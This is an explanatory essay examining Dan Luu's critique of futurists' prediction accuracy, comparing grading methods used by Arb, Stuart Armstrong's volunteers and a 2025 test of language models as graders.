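Luu disagrees with Kurzweil's defenders, who say that a low accuracy rate is respectable for someone who makes wild predictions. He argues that this would be true only if the correct predictions were also wild, and most of Kurzweil's were safe, such as the continued slow spread of cochlear implants and the absence of a global economic collapse.

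Luu imagines one person who makes 40 boring predictions and gets 7 right, and another who does the same but adds 22 wild ones that all fail. He sees no reason to give the second person extra credit, which seems right, since anyone can add wild predictions. But grading by accuracy rate also lowers the second person's score from 17.5% to 11%. Whether they deserve the lower score depends on how likely the wild predictions were and how confidently they made them. If each had a 2% chance, all 22 would fail about 64% of the time, even for someone who knew the odds perfectly. The fault would lie in presenting them as near certainties, which Kurzweil often did.

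The argument also depends on which predictions are in the sample. The list omits Kurzweil's successful chess prediction, which was bolder than the one about implants.

### One grader

Luu graded all of the predictions himself, knowing who had made them, and usually explained his verdicts in a sentence or less. He sometimes cited evidence, such as a commodity price index to reject Kaku's prediction that raw materials would be 60% cheaper by 2020. More often he relied on general knowledge or his own experience. He rejected Dixon's prediction that all new Western homes would be "intelligent" by 2010 because he had lived in several newer ones that weren't. Those examples refute a claim about *all* homes, but they would be weak evidence against a claim about *most* homes. For Dixon's prediction of near-perfect voice recognition in phone menus, he mentioned that many people he knew preferred pushing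 buttons.

A short explanation can also be weaker than the verdict it supports. Kaku wrote that making chips with features below 100 nanometres would require X-rays or electron beams instead of ultraviolet light. Luu marked this wrong because modern factories use extreme ultraviolet. A specialist could object that engineers used to call this light "soft X-rays", which would make Kaku look nearly right. The verdict is still correct because manufacturers had gone well below 100 nanometres with ordinary ultraviolet light years before they switched to extreme ultraviolet, but Luu doesn't mention this.

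A few extra hits would change these low scores a lot, so anyone repeating the exercise could cite a source for each verdict, have a second person grade a random sample of the predictions, and publish how often the two graders agreed.

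## How other scorers graded similar predictions, and how readers judged the essay

Other people have also scored old predictions, and many found hit rates well above Luu's 3% to 10%. The gap comes partly from whom they scored and partly from how they graded.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky reported on a scoring he had commissioned from Arb Research. It covered Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Karnofsky vaguely remembered the phrase, searched for it and took the names that came up. Arb scored only their nonfiction, which wasn't what they were famous for. These choices are a decent defence against picking people because they turned out right, though one reader objected that a writer whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous might never have joined the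 Big Three.

Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and dropped predictions unrelated to technology. It labelled the rest "unambiguously right", "ambiguous or near miss" or "unambiguously wrong". Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

Karnofsky's hit rates cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead and exclude those with the middle label. The last two columns show the rates recomputed from his counts.

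| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Middle label dropped | Counted as half | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44.2% | 45.5% | 34.8% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 46.6% | 47.1% | 39.7% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 28.4% |

Giving the middle label half credit hardly changes these rates because it pulls them towards 50%, and they weren't far from 50% already. Counting the middle label as wrong lowers Asimov's rate by about nine points and Heinlein's by about three. How the middle label is treated matters much more in small categories. Of Asimov's difficult, dated predictions about technology, five were right, one was wrong and four got the middle label, so his rate is 83% if those four are left out and 50% if they count as wrong.

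Luu would drop the ambiguous cases but count near misses as wrong. Arb put both under one label, so Asimov's rate under Luu's rule can only be narrowed to between 35% and 44%.

Karnofsky thought Asimov looked impressive, Heinlein bad and Clarke somewhere in between. He wrote that one could call them "mediocre" collectively, but not "hopeless". Leech (2022) similarly concluded in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky concedes that no benchmark separates "fine" from "bad", and that he had to look at the predictions and judge how hard they were.

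Arb tried to measure this by having its scorers rate each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something prescient with no trend behind it. Only one of Heinlein's 19 correct predictions was rated 4 or 5, compared with 16 of his wrong ones, so nearly all of his 32% comes from easier predictions, such as that there would be no time travel. Clarke did better on the difficult ones, with 58% right compared with 47% overall. But the scorers rated difficulty decades later, so hindsight may have affected their ratings.

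### How much of the gap is leniency

Luu concedes that the three writers still score significantly higher than his futurists when near misses count as misses. He also objects to the hits themselves, because Arb's "unambiguously right" entries include hedged statements and trends that were already under way. They also include several questions about whether computers would make sport too predictable to be worth betting on, which no outcome could have made false.

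The Clarke spreadsheet contains more cases like these. Arb marked as right a remark that "we should start worrying about a higher level of values" for military robots, and noted beside it that this was "almost too vague to mean anything". Clarke also wrote that we may one day have machines that organise solid matter "from the atoms upwards". Arb counted this as a correct prediction of 3D printing, despite the "may" and despite the fact that 3D printers don't work atom by atom. Another entry marked right is that the years from 1973 to 1993 produced no tangible progress in space exploration, although Voyager 2 flew past Uranus and Neptune in that period. (Karnofsky's rates exclude this one because it looked only seven years ahead.)

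Arb also splits sentences that Luu would keep whole. Clarke expected that by 2019 the descendants of factory robots would have advanced to six kinds of job. Arb graded the jobs separately, giving credit for undersea exploration, heavy construction, crime fighting and nuclear inspection, and marking "cybernetic companions" wrong. Under Luu's rule for "and", the whole prediction would count as a single miss.

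Only a very harsh regrading would close the gap, though. Even with the middle label counted as wrong, a grader would have to throw out about 107 of Clarke's 129 hits, 18 of Asimov's 23 and 14 of Heinlein's 19 as unscoreable to bring each writer down to Dixon's 10%. Luu says he would have declined to rate "many" of the hits and marked "quite a few" of the others wrong, but he doesn't give a count. Unless he would have rejected about four in five hits, the three writers did do better than Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon, at least on the kinds of statement they chose to make.

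Those statements were often vague. Arb's data collector agreed with a reader that most of the entries are extremely far from the clearly resolvable questions modern forecasters use. This supports Luu's complaint that Karnofsky shouldn't use these rates to vouch for precise forecasts like his own. A 45% hit rate on vague predictions is weak evidence of how well someone would do on dated ones.

Arb offered readers $5 for every spreadsheet cell they got it to change. Heinlein had predicted that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb had marked this correct. After a reader objected, the data collector agreed to change it to "ambiguous", although the reader still considered it a complete miss. Arb had also wrongly recorded Asimov as expecting permanent space cities within ten years of 1990. When another reader questioned this, Arb moved the prediction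 to its list of unresolved ones, because the passage mentioned only the year 3000, although the book was mostly about the year 2000. Luu counts the bounty in Arb's favour. It works best on mistakes like these, and less well when the scorer and the reader disagree about how generous to be.

Karnofsky also cites a 2002 paper on *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which judged about 45% of them accurate. Muehlhauser concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, because he took them to be 90–95% sure. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but denies that this makes their predictions useless, since being right 45% of the time about something nonobvious can be worth a lot. The distinction is fair, but it depends on the predictions being nonobvious. Karnofsky himself says that the results of two other papers, which found 76% and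 37% of predictions accurate, are hard to interpret without a feel for how challenging the predictions were.

### Volunteers grade Kurzweil

Kurzweil is the only one of Luu's futurists who also appears in Karnofsky's survey. Kurzweil's grades there come from two projects by Stuart Armstrong, who organised *Assessing Kurzweil*.

Armstrong first graded ten randomly chosen Kurzweil predictions for 2009 himself. He found five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and couldn't classify one. A reader who graded the same ten before looking at Armstrong's answers gave Kurzweil 10–20%. The reader thought the grades differed mainly because Armstrong accepted a prediction if most of it was solid, while the reader wanted every part to be basically right. Armstrong was surprised, since he had thought he was erring on the harsh side.

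He then recruited nine volunteers, whose ratings produced the 42% for "true or weakly true". According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, a separate group recruited through a site called Youtopia gave lower ratings. Only 30% of its ratings were true or weakly true, twelve points below the first group's figure, and 57% were false or weakly false.

Luu counts only 506 ratings for the 172 predictions for 2009, or about three each. He says that Armstrong rated all 172, but *Assessing Kurzweil* credits a volunteer named Olivia Schaefer with doing that. Luu suggests keeping Armstrong's ratings and discarding the rest, but anyone who does this would first need to confirm which ratings are Armstrong's.

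In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. This time 34 volunteers sent in 3,078 ratings, about 29 for each statement, on a scale from 1 (true) through 3 (cannot decide) to 5 (false). That is enough data to show how much a score depends on the method of combining the ratings.

### Five ways to count the same votes

| Rule for "true" | Result | What it measures |
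|---|---|---|
| Pool all the votes | 12% of votes | How often a volunteer said "true" |
| Mean below 1.5 | 3 of 105 (3%) | Predictions that almost nobody disputed |
| Median is "true" | 6 of 105 (6%) | Predictions that at least half the raters called true |
| Mean below 2 | 8 of 105 (8%) | Predictions that did better than "weakly true" on average |
| "True" is the most common vote | 14 of 105 (13%) | Predictions for which no other grade got more votes |

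Luu calls the pooled figure nonsensical and uses the mean, rounded to the nearest grade, which gives 3 out of 105. The counts for the other rules come from a reader on LessWrong, the discussion site where Armstrong published his results. The reader also tried removing nine volunteers who had left substantial gaps, and got the same counts.

Luu is right that 12% of votes isn't the same as 12% of predictions. If 100 people rate 100 predictions and all agree that 12 are true and 88 are false, 12% of the votes are "true". The figure is also 12% if each prediction gets 12 "true" votes and 88 "false" ones, but then no prediction has a majority of "true" votes.

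Karnofsky makes this mistake at the other end of the scale. He writes that 52% of the *predictions* for 2019 were flatly false, but 52% is the share of votes that rated them that way.

Luu also rejects the pooled figure because volunteers chose which predictions to rate. This could distort the figure badly if, for example, people rated only the predictions they thought were true. But 24 of the 34 volunteers rated all 105 predictions, and they cast 2,520 of the 3,078 votes, or 82%. Even if the other ten had voted "false" every time, those 24 would have voted "true" only about 15% of the time. Armstrong also left out four volunteers who had skipped predictions, and the results stayed the same to two significant figures. The objection is much stronger for the 2009 data, where most volunteers rated fewer than half of the predictions.

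Rounding the mean is also flawed, because a few dissenters can decide the result. If 26 of 30 raters say "true" (1) and four say "false" (5), the mean is 1.53 and the prediction drops to "weakly true". "True" was the most common grade for Kurzweil's prediction about cochlear implants, but the mean was about 2.5 because many raters chose 4 or 5. They may have interpreted "widely used" differently. Luu gave Kurzweil credit for few things, and cochlear implants were one of them, yet this prediction would fail the rule Luu applies to Armstrong's volunteers.

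Taking the mean also counts "cannot decide" as halfway between true and false. A prediction that every rater marked "cannot decide" would get a 3, the same score as one that split the raters evenly between true and false.

Rounding makes "false" rarer too. Only 32 of the 105 predictions had a mean of 4.5 or more, which leaves 70 in the middle. Luu compares the 3% with his own results, but his rates leave out the predictions he couldn't judge. Of the 35 predictions on which the volunteers reached a firm verdict, 3 were true, or about 9%. That isn't quite his method either, since he would count many of the other 70 as wrong, but it shows how much the 3% depends on putting so many predictions in the middle and keeping them in the denominator.

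The median is probably the best of these rules for estimating how many predictions came true. It depends on whether at least half the raters accepted the prediction, and a few eccentric votes can't change the result. A mean below 1.5 is better for finding examples that hardly anyone will dispute. The most common vote is the least reliable rule because, with five grades, "true" can come first with barely more than a fifth of the votes.

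The 2019 predictions don't look good under any of these rules. About 24% of the pooled votes on them were "true" or "weakly true", and roughly two thirds were "false" or "weakly false". Karnofsky also called them much worse than the 2009 set, and his verdict of "mediocre" to "fine" covered both sets.

### What readers made of Luu's grading

The LessWrong reader who recounted the votes thought Luu's description of the 2019 method was basically accurate, and agreed that nobody should defer to these totals. They hadn't looked into the other scorings that Luu criticises, so they weren't endorsing his remarks about Arb. But they objected to his claim that any prediction graded below "true" is false as written. A volunteer's "weakly true" is an opinion about a prediction. It might mean that one clause failed, that the event came a year late, or that the volunteer wasn't sure of the facts. Luu can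 fairly apply his strict rule to Kurzweil's sentences, but to apply it to other people's grades he would have to know why they gave them. The same reader went through the 14 predictions for which "true" was the most common vote and accepted eight, of which they considered five or six nontrivial. Eight out of 105 is about 8%, close to Luu's figure for Kurzweil.

Readers were less impressed by the way Luu dismissed the volunteers. He argued that popular comments on sites like LessWrong are often obviously wrong, so a vote among LessWrong readers shouldn't count for much. His example was behind a paywall, and one reader bought a subscription to find it. It was the top comment replying to someone who had asked why so few cars have six doors. The comment, which had five upvotes, said that extra doors add cost and make a car less safe in a crash, and that few buyers would pay for them. The readers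 who discussed it thought it might well be right, and that either way one comment was far too little evidence for Luu's claim.

Upvotes are also a poor guide to how well people grade, because voters on a comment can see what is already popular, whereas Armstrong's volunteers filled in their own forms. Armstrong's first project offers better evidence for Luu's worry. Its LessWrong volunteers were twelve points more generous to Kurzweil than the Youtopia group. Both groups may be wrong, but the difference suggests that the results depend on where a scorer finds the graders.

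The most serious mistake readers found was in the appendix, where Luu criticised a model by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that estimates when transformative AI will arrive. An earlier version of the essay said the chance of such AI by 2100 was 34% if computers became 144 times more cost-effective, and 52% if they improved by another factor of six. A further factor of 10,000 raised the chance only to 78%. Luu called these results nonsensical because a sixfold improvement seemed to matter almost as much as a ten-thousandfold one.

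But the 34% was for no improvement at all. The step from 34% to 52% therefore covers a factor of 864, or about three powers of ten, and the step from 52% to 78% covers four. Both work out to roughly six percentage points per power of ten, as expected from a model that spreads its probability fairly evenly. Luu made this mistake in an appendix where he complains that almost no one reads what they cite. A commenter who disclosed being married to Cotra worked out these figures and suspected that Luu had misread another blogger's summary of the model.

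After the reader ESRogs pointed out the error, Luu corrected the passage and added a note calling the error "fairly major". He said he had been lucky, because the error affected only one example out of many and the model's reasoning still looked poor to him without that example. He also said that wrongly accusing a predictor of an error would matter much more if the predictor had made few mistakes.

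### Letting a language model do the grading

Scoring by hand is slow. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025), Spicer tested whether language models could extract and score the predictions instead. He also mentioned Luu's essay as a sign that people disagree about this kind of grading.

Spicer gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, a newspaper article by Asimov and asked them to list the article's predictions about technology. He then had a model score each prediction on Arb's scale, which gives two points for a right prediction, one for an ambiguous one or a near miss, and none for a wrong one. In the run he reported, the model listed 15 predictions and Arb had 14. Ten predictions were on both lists, and seven of those had the same score. Because there were only ten, the 95% interval for the agreement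 rate is wide, from about 40% to 89%.

Four of Arb's predictions were missing from the model's list. Spicer thinks the model left out two about fertility because they didn't seem technological, and merged two about space with similar ones.

The number of predictions also changed from run to run. GPT-4o found 6 to 17 in the same article, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable, while o1 found 12 to 17. If three of Asimov's predictions were correct and every run included them, his accuracy would be 50% with 6 predictions and 18% with 17. Someone using a model this way should settle the list of predictions and check it by hand before asking for grades.

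The models generally graded more harshly than Arb, and Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring their scores closer to Arb's. This makes the 70% agreement less informative, because he tuned the model towards the answers he then compared it with. The tuning also makes sense only if Arb's grades are the right target. A model that gave Clarke no credit for the remark about robot values would have agreed with Arb less often, but Luu would have thought it the better grader. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones may well be more consistent, but a scorer would still have to tell them how strict to be.
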